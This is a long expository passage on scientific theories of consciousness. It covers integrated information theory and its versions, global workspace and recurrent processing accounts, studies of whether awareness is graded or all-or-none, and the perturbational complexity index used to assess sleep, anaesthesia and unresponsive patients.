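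The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that exclusion conflicts with intrinsicality, because whether a set of units is conscious depends on whether some larger set that includes it has a higher φs, and that depends on things outside it. *Integrated information theory* replies that intrinsicality requires only that consciousness not depend on an outside observer's point of view. This makes the two axioms consistent, but it is still odd that a new connection elsewhere could stop a set of units from being conscious in its own right, even if nothing inside it changed. The issue is especially serious for divided brains, where each half and the whole are rival candidates for consciousness.

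The theory applies the same rule to scale. A researcher could describe a brain in terms of atoms, neurons or whole regions, with time steps of a millisecond or a minute. Each neuron could have two states, firing or not, or many states based on how often it fires. The theory calls such a choice of units, time steps and states a grain, and holds that the true grain is the one that gives the complex the highest φs. A group of smaller units can count as a single larger unit only if its φs is higher than that of any smaller set within it. Otherwise a researcher could get an integrated system out of units that aren't integrated themselves.

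### From φs to Φ

Once the calculation has found a complex, it works out the complex's causal structure. It takes every group of units within the complex and finds the cause and effect that the group specifies. If the group does this in a way that no cut leaves intact, the result is a distinction, with a value φd calculated much like φs. A distinction must also agree with the cause and effect that the system as a whole specifies. When distinctions specify the same units in the same states, they form a relation, with a value

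φr = units in the overlap × lowest value of (φd / units in that distinction's cause and effect)

Φ adds everything up:

Φ = Σφd + Σφr

In the pair with both connections, A specifies a cause and an effect that both concern B, and B specifies a cause and an effect that both concern A. Each of these distinctions has a φd of 1 ibit. Together, A and B specify nothing beyond what they specify separately, so there is no third distinction. The two distinctions concern different units, so no relation links them. But within each distinction, the cause and effect concern the same unit in the same state, and this overlap counts as a relation worth 1 ibit. The two distinctions and two relations give a Φ of 4 ibits. If one connection is removed, there is no complex and therefore no Φ to calculate.

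φs determines which systems are conscious, and Φ is meant to be the quantity of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues found in their examples that the two can differ widely.

| System | φs (ibits) | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six copying units | 1.74 | 7.65 |
| First three-unit coin counter | 2 | 21.01 |
| Second three-unit coin counter | 2 | 3.64 |

The two coin counters do the same job and have the same φs, but their internal wiring gives one almost six times as much Φ as the other. The ring has only single-unit distinctions, so relations have little to link. When Albantakis and colleagues connected six units as a denser lattice with more specialised parts, the system had 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747 ibits. They think that much of the cortex at the back of the brain is arranged similarly, which would make it a good candidate for the main complex.

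These structures are also so large that a full calculation is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units. Six units can have at most 63 distinctions, but up to 2⁶³ − 1 relations, or about nine billion billion. Formulas can add up the relations without listing them, but the number of possible cuts, subsets and grains also grows very quickly with the number of units.

### Changes since 2004

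Tononi's first version used capital Φ for the effective information across a system's weakest division, which depended on the system's wiring but not on its present state. Version 2.0 made the measure depend on that state. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) formally defines integrated information in this version as what the whole generates beyond what its parts generate independently. Version 3.0, presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), added the explicit axioms and postulates and an early form of the causal structure. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) describes that version's Φ as the information in this structure that is lost under the least damaging one-way cut.

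| Version | Present state matters | Causes or effects | How it measures a difference | What Φ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2004) | No | Both | Effective information | Loss across the weakest division |
| 2.0 (2008) | Yes | Causes only | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Information in the whole beyond its parts |
| 3.0 (2014) | Yes | Both | Earth mover's distance | Part of the causal structure lost to the weakest cut |
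| 4.0 (2023) | Yes | Both | Intrinsic difference | Sum over the whole causal structure |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance are standard ways to compare probability distributions. Intrinsic difference, which the formulas above use, is the product of a probability and a logarithm. The most important change in 4.0 is that φs and Φ have separate roles. In version 3.0, one number was used both to select the conscious system and to measure its quantity of consciousness, and it reflected only what the weakest cut destroyed.

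The definition is still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a fully deterministic system has no alternatives from its own perspective, so it can't make a difference to itself. They cap φs at a new quantity, intrinsic differentiation. For the specified effect, this is −log₂ p(effect | now), and the cause has a matching formula. When the outcome is certain, intrinsic differentiation is 0, so the pair of perfect copiers, which had 2 ibits in version 4.0, now has none. If each unit copies correctly nine times in ten, the 4.0 formula gives 1.37 ibits and the revised one gives 0.30.

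Under the revised theory, consciousness therefore requires some unpredictability. For a single unit that tends to keep its own state, Mayner and colleagues find that φs peaks at 0.427 ibits when the unit keeps its state 74.4% of the time. The revision also affects the choice of grain. In one example, two units each tend to turn on only if both are already on, and a researcher can treat them either separately or as one larger unit. At an error rate of 5%, the earlier formula favoured the larger unit. The revised formula favours the two separate units unless the error rate is above 9.6%.

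Mayner and colleagues present the change as a closer fit to the same axioms. But Albantakis and colleagues had already said that the measures in version 4.0 were the only ones that satisfied the postulates. If the same axioms can support both formulas, and they give different answers on whether the simplest loop is conscious, the axioms constrain the mathematics less tightly than that claim suggests.

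*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024, revised 2026) compared measures from several versions of the theory in simulated agents. The agents moved around a racetrack, used two sensors to detect the walls, and learned an internal model that predicted what the sensors would register next. The model had two, three or four binary units. For each size, the researchers trained 1,000 agents for 50,000 steps and regularly calculated a measure in the style of version 2.0, the Φ of version 3.0, and both φs and Φ from version 4.0.

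The Φ of version 4.0 correlated with φs and with the Φ of version 3.0, but less strongly with the 2.0-style measure, and the values were on very different scales. The measures also differed in how closely they followed learning. Among agents with four units, those that predicted their sensors better had clearly higher values on the 2.0-style measure, with a somewhat weaker link for version 3.0. φs had almost no relation to how well an agent had predicted a particular observation.

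Langer and colleagues regard even a weak correlation between such different formulas as a sign of consistency. That is fair for the research programme, but the theory identifies consciousness with one particular quantity, so evidence that a 2.0-style measure follows learning, for example, gives little support to version 4.0. The comparison is also limited because the 2.0-style measure takes account of the agent's actions while the others look only at the internal units, and because the model is very small, with only four units.

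### Systems with memory

All these calculations assume that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. *Integrated information theory* objects that in real systems they often depend on earlier states too. Such systems have memory in a technical sense, and the theory's formulas give no definite answer for them.

A lamp on a three-second cycle shows the difficulty. A hidden counter with three positions turns it on for one second and off for two. The counter has no memory in this sense, because its present position fixes the next one. But suppose a researcher describes the lamp only as on or off. If the lamp is off now, it will come on next if it was also off a second ago, and otherwise it will stay off, so there is no single probability of going from off to on. Intervening doesn't help, because a researcher who switches the lamp off must also choose one of the counter's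 two "off" positions.

The theory requires comparing every grain to find the one with the highest φs, and a single grain with memory leaves that comparison undefined. A defender therefore couldn't avoid the problem by doing the calculations only at the finest scale, even if physics has no memory there. According to the review, brains have memory at the grains that researchers typically use to model them. If so, version 4.0 assigns no value of φs or Φ to a human brain, which is a more serious problem than the practical difficulty of computing a huge number.

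One possible fix is to average over all histories, treating each as equally likely. For some systems, however, the average never converges as the histories get longer. One example is a random walk, in which each step moves up or down at random from the previous position. Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021 that the theory could also work with entire future trajectories instead of only the next state. But according to the review, the theory still requires calculating how one part of a system evolves when the present state of another part is unknown. The theory can assign probabilities to that unknown state, but in a system with memory those probabilities don't determine what happens next.

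The theory's proponents do have a procedure for larger units. Mayner and colleagues follow the smallest units through sequences of steps and compress the results into probabilities for the larger ones. For the lamp, this would presumably mean averaging over the two "off" positions to get a probability of ½. The procedure requires a complete, memory-free model of the smallest units. The resulting probability also describes a lamp that comes on half the time after any off second, whereas the real lamp always stays on or off for exactly as long as its counter sets.

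The review raises the more radical option of defining integrated information only from a system's arrangement at a single instant. This would remove the problem with memory, but the theory would no longer appeal directly to causes and effects, which are what distinguish two lamps that control each other from two lamps on the same hidden switch.

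## Workspace and recurrent theories: integration as a stage of processing

In integrated information theory, integration depends on what a system's present state could cause, so even inactive units can be integrated. In several other theories, the brain integrates its information streams through a process that takes a fraction of a second, requires activity, and can fail. These theories differ on which step separates consciously seeing a ball from processing it unconsciously, and the choice of step affects whether awareness of the ball should arise suddenly or gradually.

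### The global workspace

In global workspace theory, the unconscious processors that receive a broadcast also supply its content. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, each processor handles a particular kind of information in its own local network, and the workspace has room for only a few of their results at a time, so the results compete for access. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed Baars's idea by proposing that the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that link distant brain regions, including the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

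*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions for visual information to become conscious. First, neurons in the visual cortex must represent it explicitly in their firing. Second, this firing must be strong enough and last long enough to reach the workspace. Third, signals from the senses and top-down attentional signals must reinforce each other until the activity sustains itself. In this last step, called ignition, the activity spreads suddenly and makes the content available across the brain.

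Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated the process in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. Every stimulus, however brief, produced a short pulse of firing in the two areas nearest the input. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, the firing also spread to two higher areas, which sent signals back down, and the activity kept going. Ignition activates only a scattered group of neurons that represent one object, and these inhibit neurons that represent competing objects.

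In the ball example, separate processors register the red, the upward movement and the thud. If the onlooker is paying attention, the processors' results ignite one assembly that represents a red ball bouncing. If the onlooker's phone buzzes at that moment, the buzz may reach awareness only afterwards. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) brings together proponents of five theories. In it, Dehaene explains that the workspace holds one mental object at a time, but that the object can have many features, such as a speaker's face, voice and words. He accepts that evidence of people experiencing two incompatible contents at once would count against the theory.

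Features can share the workspace without merging. Dehaene describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys watching sequences of pictures. The researchers could decode from a single population of neurons which picture was showing, its place in the sequence, and whether the sequence broke a familiar pattern. The neurons encoded these facts in almost independent patterns of activity, so each could be decoded without the others. Integration in the workspace therefore mainly means making several features available to the same processes. The features don't have to depend on one another, as they would for high φs or high synergy.

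In another experiment, van Vugt and colleagues (2018) showed monkeys a dot so faint that they only sometimes reported it. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, but prefrontal neurons ignited only when they did. These neurons also ignited when a monkey reported a dot that wasn't there. Dehaene takes this as initial evidence for the theory. The false alarms are harder to interpret than he suggests, because prefrontal neurons would also ignite if they registered the monkey's decision to answer "yes" rather than its experience.

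Ignition might also have a different cause. Stephen Fleming, who defends higher-order theories in the same paper, holds that a perception is conscious only if the brain also monitors it, for example by tracking how reliable it is. His group's simulations produce something that looks like ignition because clear stimuli cause larger prediction errors, which spread through the system. A sudden spread of activity is therefore not enough to show that broadcast makes a content conscious.

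### Feedback within the senses

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places consciousness at an earlier stage than Dehaene's theory does. Lamme distinguishes four stages of visual processing. In the first 100 milliseconds or so, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract features such as colour, orientation and motion. By about 200 milliseconds, the sweep may reach frontal areas that prepare actions. At around the same time, higher visual areas start sending signals back to lower ones, beginning a repeated exchange. Finally, these exchanges extend to frontal regions, which corresponds to ignition in Dehaene's theory. Lamme argues that the exchanges within visual cortex are enough for phenomenal consciousness, and that the last stage adds the ability to remember the experience and report it.

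When the ball bounces, the forward sweep registers red, a curved edge and upward motion, and the onlooker's hand may even start to move. None of this is conscious yet. Feedback then lets neurons that respond to the whole scene influence those that respond to small parts of it. The red patch, the edge and the motion become one object against a background, and the onlooker sees a ball. Lamme's account is mainly about vision, but the thud would presumably need similar exchanges within hearing, and between hearing and sight, for the onlooker to experience the sight and the sound as one event.

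Lamme supports the theory with studies by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues. In one, the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, was active even when people couldn't see the face in front of them. They saw it only when this region interacted with lower visual areas. Another study used Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs are arranged so that people see the edges of a shape that isn't there. The researchers used activity in the visual cortex to try to decode the discs' contrast and whether they formed a figure. Masking the image, by showing another just after it to hide it, disrupted the signal for the figure but not the one for contrast. Distracting people with an earlier target affected neither.

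This is good evidence that visual integration needs feedback more than it needs attention. It is weaker evidence that feedback is sufficient for consciousness, because distracted people often say they saw nothing. Lamme would say they had an experience they could not report. Dehaene would call the figure preconscious, meaning that the brain has processed it and it could become conscious if the person attended to it.

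The same disagreement arises over memory experiments. People who see an array of objects twice often fail to notice that one has changed. But if a cue shown between the two displays points to the relevant place, they recognise the item that was replaced. Lamme concludes that they experienced the first array in rich detail and that the second display then overwrote it. However, Dehaene points to experiments in which a cue given hundreds of milliseconds after a faint stimulus makes people see it when they would otherwise have missed it. The cue in the memory experiments might therefore create the experience of the item rather than preserve it. Lamme says that the debate becomes "almost a matter of taste" once theorists use different criteria for consciousness.

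According to both recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, one-way processing is unconscious. Lamme bases this claim on experiments, whereas integrated information theory derives it from axioms. For example, the forward sweep continues under anaesthesia, while feedback disappears. In Lamme's theory, only exchanges that actually take place matter, so silent connections would not contribute to consciousness.

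### Conflicting demands on the muscles

Morsella and Poehlman (2013), in *The inevitable contrast*, describe an "integration consensus" among researchers who think that consciousness combines processes that would otherwise be independent. They add that the brain can integrate a good deal unconsciously. In ventriloquism, for example, sight and hearing give different locations for the voice, but the audience hears it coming from the puppet and feels no conflict.

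The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella therefore proposes a narrower role for consciousness, which is to let systems influence one another when they make conflicting demands on the skeletal muscles, the ones we control voluntarily. A swimmer under water, for example, has a strong urge to breathe in and an equally strong reason not to. Both demands concern the same muscles, and the swimmer feels the conflict. By contrast, the muscles that narrow the pupil in bright light work without any felt urge. On this account, consciousness brings competing inclinations together so that the resulting action takes account of more than one of them. Morsella and Poehlman note that when a neurological condition separates action from consciousness, actions often seem impulsive or inappropriate, as if relevant information had failed to influence them.

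Some of their evidence comes from a task in which people press one button for the letters S and M and another for P and H. They must respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the others. In SSPSS, the surrounding letters are assigned to the wrong button, while in SSMSS they differ from the middle letter but are assigned to the same button. People do worse on rows like SSPSS. They also rate their urge to make a mistake from 1 to 8, and report the weakest urge when all the letters are identical.

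These results fit the idea that we are especially aware of conflicts over action. But Morsella and Poehlman also cite recordings in which motor neurons fired for an action the subject was not going to take, and note that people seem unaware of this activity. So plans can compete in the brain without the competition becoming conscious. The account is also less helpful in explaining the experience of someone who just watches the ball. Nothing then competes for the muscles, yet the colour, movement and sound still form one experience.

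Lamme's theory allows feedback to begin gradually. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, group his theory with those that treat awareness as graded. Morsella's account is compatible with awareness being either graded or all-or-none.

| | Global workspace | Recurrent processing | Morsella |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Results from unconscious specialists | Features from the forward sweep | Inclinations to act |
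| What combines it | Competition and ignition | Feedback between sensory areas | Interaction in consciousness |
| What comes out | One content, available to many systems | A unified percept | An action that reflects several demands |
| Sudden or gradual | Sudden | Usually taken to be gradual | Either |

### Two clusters of responses

Researchers can use the attentional blink to test whether awareness is sudden. People who notice one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target that follows within about half a second. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate how visible the second target, a word, had been. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the ends ("not seen" and "maximal visibility"). People mostly didn't use the middle positions. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or failed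 to detect it at all.

Lecture slides by Dehaene (2026) show how brain activity developed in a later version of this experiment. Electrical responses to seen and unseen words were the same at 96 milliseconds and still similar at 180. They diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds. In the late waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds, the difference was all-or-none. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) found a similar pattern with a different method, flashing a digit for 16 milliseconds and masking it after a variable delay. As the delay increased, visibility rose along a steep curve, and the ratings again clustered at the two ends of the scale.

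Other researchers did find intermediate ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reports that Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, found medium visibility for words during the blink, so Sergent and Dehaene's result did not replicate. It also cites medium ratings for masked shapes, moving dots and faint gratings, and for words in Sergent and Dehaene's own paper when a mask hid them instead of the blink.

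The 21-point scale may have contributed to the original result. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, report that people choose ratings near the ends of this scale more often than their experience seems to justify. But they did not find a bias large enough to split one broad cluster of ratings into two. Ratings of the masked words also suggest that Sergent and Dehaene's volunteers would use the middle of the scale when they had a reason to.

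### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Many studies that find intermediate awareness use the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale. *Seeing without Seeing?* explains how its designers let volunteers develop the steps themselves. The volunteers looked at triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and described how clear each had been in whatever way they liked. All of them chose a scale with several points, and they generally agreed on four. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reproduces the descriptions that Ramsøy and Overgaard gave to later volunteers, which come to roughly this:

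| Step | What the observer reports |
|---|---|
| No experience | No impression of the stimulus, and every answer feels like a guess |
| Brief glimpse | A feeling that something appeared, but nothing more specific |
| Almost clear experience | An ambiguous impression, with some aspects more vivid than others, and near certainty about the answer |
| Clear experience | An unambiguous impression and no doubt about the answer |

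*Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard and colleagues, 2006) challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion. According to Windey and Cleeremans' summary of the results, accuracy and clarity rose roughly linearly as the stimulus lasted longer, and ratings were spread across the scale.

Average ratings can hide differences in how the ratings are spread. If one observer rates half the trials 1 and the other half 4, while another rates half of them 2 and half 3, both average 2.5, but the first never reports intermediate awareness. A smooth rise in average ratings can therefore come from sudden transitions if the point at which a stimulus becomes visible varies between trials.

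### What a middle rating expresses

Even a middle rating on a single trial could mean something other than partial awareness. The descriptions of the last two steps mention certainty about the answer as well as the experience itself, so a person could choose "almost clear" after a clear experience because of doubt about the task. *A theory of visibility measures* also criticises the descriptions for not specifying which aspect of the stimulus they refer to.

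Windey and Cleeremans describe a 2014 experiment that supports this worry for words. People saw coloured words and judged either the colour or whether the word named an animal or an object. They used the middle visibility rating in both tasks. In the word task, accuracy was at chance for the lowest rating but about 90% for both the middle and the highest, so the three ratings seem to correspond to only two levels of perception. Some people may have used the middle rating because they felt they were supposed to use the whole scale.

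In the colour task, however, accuracy rose gradually from one rating to the next. If middle ratings reflected only uncertainty, people would have to give the same rating after seeing no colour on some trials and after seeing it clearly on others. This is possible, because the accuracy figures are averages, but a partly clear view of the colour is a more natural explanation. *Seeing without Seeing?* likewise reports that people answered faster and more accurately as their clarity ratings rose. This is weaker evidence for partly clear experience, since confidence would often rise with speed and accuracy too. *Modelling visibility judgments* found that a model with only continuous quantities could describe people's ratings adequately, so explaining them doesn't require an all-or-none step.

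A middle rating might instead reflect coarse content. Kouider and colleagues (2010) developed this idea as the partial awareness hypothesis, which is compatible with global workspace theory. On this hypothesis, different levels of a stimulus can become conscious separately, and each may do so suddenly. A person who briefly sees the word BAT might make out the B and the A but not the T, and an onlooker might see something red fly past without seeing that it was a ball. Both would have reason to choose a middle rating, even though they may be fully aware of the letters or the colour.

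Windey and Cleeremans apply this reasoning to single pixels. If each pixel were either seen or unseen, a gradual increase in the number of seen pixels would still produce a smooth range of experiences. They think we can reasonably call this range graded even if every step is all-or-none. But the variation here is in the content. As they put it, if something is "a little bit there", it is there, so a brief glimpse is still an experience.

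### Level of processing

Windey and Cleeremans propose that the type of task explains much of the conflict. Colours blend into one another, and a patch of red is still red if an observer sees only half of it, but seeing three of a word's four letters is not the same as seeing the word. They therefore expect awareness to be more gradual when people judge simple features and more sudden when they judge meaning. In support, they note that evidence for gradual awareness came mostly from experiments with simple stimuli, and evidence for sudden awareness mostly from experiments with words and numbers.

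Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans tested this in 2013 by changing the question while keeping the stimuli the same. People saw coloured digits and judged either the colour or the size of the number. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* reports that both accuracy and rated visibility rose less steeply in the colour task. Windey and Cleeremans acknowledge that slopes alone could not distinguish graded from all-or-none experience. Later studies of how often people used the middle ratings gave mixed results. Anzulewicz and colleagues found that people used them more in a low-level task than in a high-level one, but the 2014 experiment with coloured words did not show this.

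The proposal also does not easily explain why words sometimes produce intermediate ratings. Sergent and Dehaene found that ratings formed two clusters for words in the attentional blink but were intermediate for masked words, and Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn found intermediate ratings even in the blink. Partial awareness of letters might explain this. If so, ratings depend on how many separately visible parts a stimulus has, as well as on the level of the task.

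### Attention and recent experiments

Attention may also affect how gradual awareness is. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with a task fail to report something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested whether these people are completely unaware, as researchers have often assumed, in five experiments with about 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. Of these, 63.6% correctly answered a follow-up question about which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

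People also seem cautious about saying they noticed something. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those who were shown an extra object said they noticed one, and so did 7.2% of those who were shown none. In the standard model that Nartker and colleagues use, people with the same sensitivity and no bias would have said so about 84% and 16% of the time, respectively. Some of those classed as blind to the object may therefore have had at least a weak impression of it.

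Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention may degrade awareness instead of abolishing it, and they favour treating awareness as graded. But each person had only one critical trial, so the results describe the group. If 27% of those who denied noticing the line had actually seen it clearly and the rest had guessed, the group would also have scored about 63.6%. The experiment is a strong reason to distrust a simple "no", but it can't distinguish many faint experiences from a few clear ones that people failed to report. Unconscious processing could also account for some of the correct answers.

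Kumar and Srinivasan varied attention more directly. In their first experiment, volunteers saw a ring of six letters over a grey photograph for 100 milliseconds. They had to find an X or an N, either among various other letters (high load) or among Os (low load). They then said whether the photograph showed an indoor or an outdoor scene and rated its clarity on a version of the Perceptual Awareness Scale. The photographs had eight levels of contrast, from 3% to 24%. After excluding eight people whose results fitted the model badly, the researchers analysed 25. For each person, they fitted this curve to the accuracy scores and to the average ratings:

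f(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp((c − x)/d))

Here x is the contrast, a and b are the lowest and highest values of the curve, c is its midpoint, and d measures how gradually it rises.

| | High load | Low load |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint for accuracy (c) | 9.7% contrast | 8.3% contrast |
| Gradualness of accuracy (d) | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Gradualness of clarity ratings (d) | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |

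A curve of this shape completes the middle 80% of its rise over about 4.4 × d. For clarity ratings, this range was therefore nearly 13 percentage points of contrast under high load, compared with about 8 under low load. Kumar and Srinivasan found the same effect in a second experiment, where they added visual noise to the scenes. They conclude that awareness becomes more graded when people have less attention available.

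Because these ratings are averages, sudden transitions at different levels of contrast could also produce a gentle slope. Attention probably varies more from trial to trial when the letter task is hard. But that variation should also have flattened the accuracy curve, and its steepness hardly changed. A defender of sudden awareness would have to say that accuracy and clarity depend on different thresholds. The result also counts against the view that the level of processing determines whether awareness is gradual or sudden, because people made the same indoor-or-outdoor judgement under both loads.

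### Early and late brain signals

The theories disagree about which brain signals mark the start of experience. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) describes two candidates. The P3b, a late positive wave, is a proposed sign that information has entered the global workspace. The visual awareness negativity appears earlier, around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, over the back of the head, and some researchers link it to phenomenal consciousness. If the early signal grew gradually and the late one switched on suddenly, experience could be graded while access to it was all-or-none.

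*Neural electrophysiological correlates of detection and identification awareness* describes how Tagliabue and colleagues tested both signals. People judged whether a faint grating was light or dark and rated its visibility on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Both the early negativity and the late positive wave became stronger as the ratings rose. This graded late wave differs from the all-or-none one Dehaene found, perhaps because his volunteers were reading words.

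However, an upward trend across four ratings does not show that each step made a difference, because a signal that jumped between "no experience" and "brief glimpse" and then stayed level would also produce one. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* notes that several earlier recordings couldn't examine the steps separately because researchers had merged some of the ratings. In one masking study, they had combined "no experience" with "brief glimpse", removing the boundary that matters most for whether awareness begins suddenly.

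Lamme also points to experiments that connect the P3b with reporting and performing a task more than with experience. If he is right, a sudden late wave would reflect how people come to report a stimulus, and their experience of it could still have developed gradually. Dehaene classes gradual activity before ignition as preconscious processing, so on his view even a smooth early signal would not show that consciousness arrived by degrees.

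## Measuring integration in human brains

Researchers use visibility ratings to test how single contents, such as a word or a patch of colour, become conscious. They can also compare global states, such as wakefulness, deep sleep and anaesthesia, in the same person to see whether integration falls along with consciousness. They cannot calculate Φ for a brain, and recordings of spontaneous activity do not show whether brain areas influence one another or only share a source. For the most successful measure so far, researchers therefore intervene on the brain and record what changes, an idea borrowed from integrated information theory.

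### From a magnetic pulse to a number

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A coil held over the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into one spot on the cortex and makes the neurons there fire. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers average the recordings from roughly 150 to 250 pulses so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.

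Next, a model of the head converts the scalp recordings into estimates of the current at many locations in the cortex. A statistical test then determines whether the response at each location and moment was significant. The results form a grid of 1s (significant) and 0s (not significant), with a row for each location and a column for each moment.

The researchers then use Lempel–Ziv complexity to measure how far the grid can be compressed. The algorithm reads through a sequence of digits and starts a new stretch whenever it can no longer copy from earlier digits. It divides sixteen zeros into 2 stretches, 0101010101010101 into 3, and 0001101001000101 into 6.

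The last step is a correction for the proportion of 1s. A grid with very few 1s compresses well just because almost every digit is 0. Its entropy is also low, for the same reason that a biased coin has a low entropy. If 5% of the digits are 1s, the entropy is 0.29 bits per digit, compared with 1 bit if half of them are. Dividing by this entropy gives

PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of stretches, *L* the number of digits and *H* the entropy per digit. A large, perfectly repetitive grid would score close to 0 and a large random one close to 1. This is why the averaging and the significance test matter so much, since noise that survived them would look like complexity.

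A response can score low in two ways. If brain areas no longer affect one another, the pulse produces 1s in a few rows for areas near the coil and leaves the other rows blank. If the areas all react in the same way, 1s fill much of the grid, but the rows repeat the same pattern. The score is high only when the response spreads to many areas and each responds differently. Casali and colleagues found all three patterns in one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, the response was widespread and varied, with a PCI of 0.51. In NREM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response (0.21), and a stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the cortex (0.23).

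The index counts only activity that follows the pulse, so a hidden common source adds little to it. The index also avoids a problem with measures of synchrony alone, which can rise when people lose consciousness. Casali and colleagues cite studies in which the coherence of brain signals increased under the anaesthetic propofol.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and dreaming

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy volunteers awake, and 24 of them again in NREM sleep or under an anaesthetic.

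| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, full anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, lighter sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |

The highest score in a state the researchers classed as unconscious was 0.31, which later became the cut-off. The lowest score in an alert person was 0.44. In awake volunteers, neither the location of the pulse on the cortex nor its strength significantly affected the score. The three drugs act on the brain in different ways, so the fall in scores is unlikely to be a side effect of one of them.

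In all of these comparisons, the unconscious people were also unresponsive, so PCI might measure the ability to respond instead of consciousness. Dreamers are conscious but unresponsive, and one volunteer who scored 0.46 in REM sleep described a dream on waking. One dreamer is not much evidence, but ketamine provides a similar test. *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* cites a later study that compared ketamine with propofol and xenon. All three drugs left volunteers unresponsive. Volunteers given ketamine reported vivid experiences afterwards, while the others reported none, and PCI stayed high only under ketamine.

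The low scores in NREM sleep are harder to interpret because people woken from it sometimes report dreaming. Tagliazucchi and colleagues argue that researchers need to establish the absence of experience even in the deepest stages. The six sleepers may all have been unconscious, but their stage of sleep alone does not prove it.

The volunteers under lighter sedation responded only to mild prodding or to their names spoken loudly or repeatedly. Casali and colleagues treat these volunteers' scores as evidence that PCI follows graded changes in the level of consciousness. However, each score summarises the response to many pulses over several minutes, so an intermediate score could come from a steady intermediate state or from a volunteer drifting between two states during the session.

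### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors usually judge whether brain-injured patients are conscious by checking whether they react, but this can fail if the injury has damaged hearing, movement or language. PCI requires no reaction. Casali and colleagues used it with 20 patients who had emerged from a coma. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some behaviour beyond reflexes, such as following an object with their eyes. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed.

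| Diagnosis | Patients | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Recovered functional communication | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Every vegetative patient scored 0.31 or less and every other patient scored higher, but the highest vegetative score was only 0.01 below the lowest score among the others. The other three groups overlapped, so scores did not always distinguish their diagnoses. Casali and colleagues called for a larger independent sample.

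Because unresponsive patients can't confirm a score, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including brain-injured patients able to communicate. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that they then applied it to 38 minimally conscious and 43 vegetative patients, and that 94% of the minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off (the index's sensitivity).

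*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a replication with 24 new patients. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 92%. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 62% to nearly 100%. Of the 11 unresponsive patients, seven had low scores and four had high ones.

Those four patients may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Its high sensitivity doesn't settle this, because that figure covers patients whose behaviour already suggested consciousness. The study also used each patient's highest score across several stimulation sites. This is sensible because a pulse to damaged cortex can give a misleadingly low score, but more attempts also raise the chance of a falsely high one. Casarotto and colleagues conclude only that high-scoring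 patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that their behaviour does not express. As a check, Casali and colleagues suggest testing patients who seem vegetative but whose brain activity changes consistently when someone gives them instructions.

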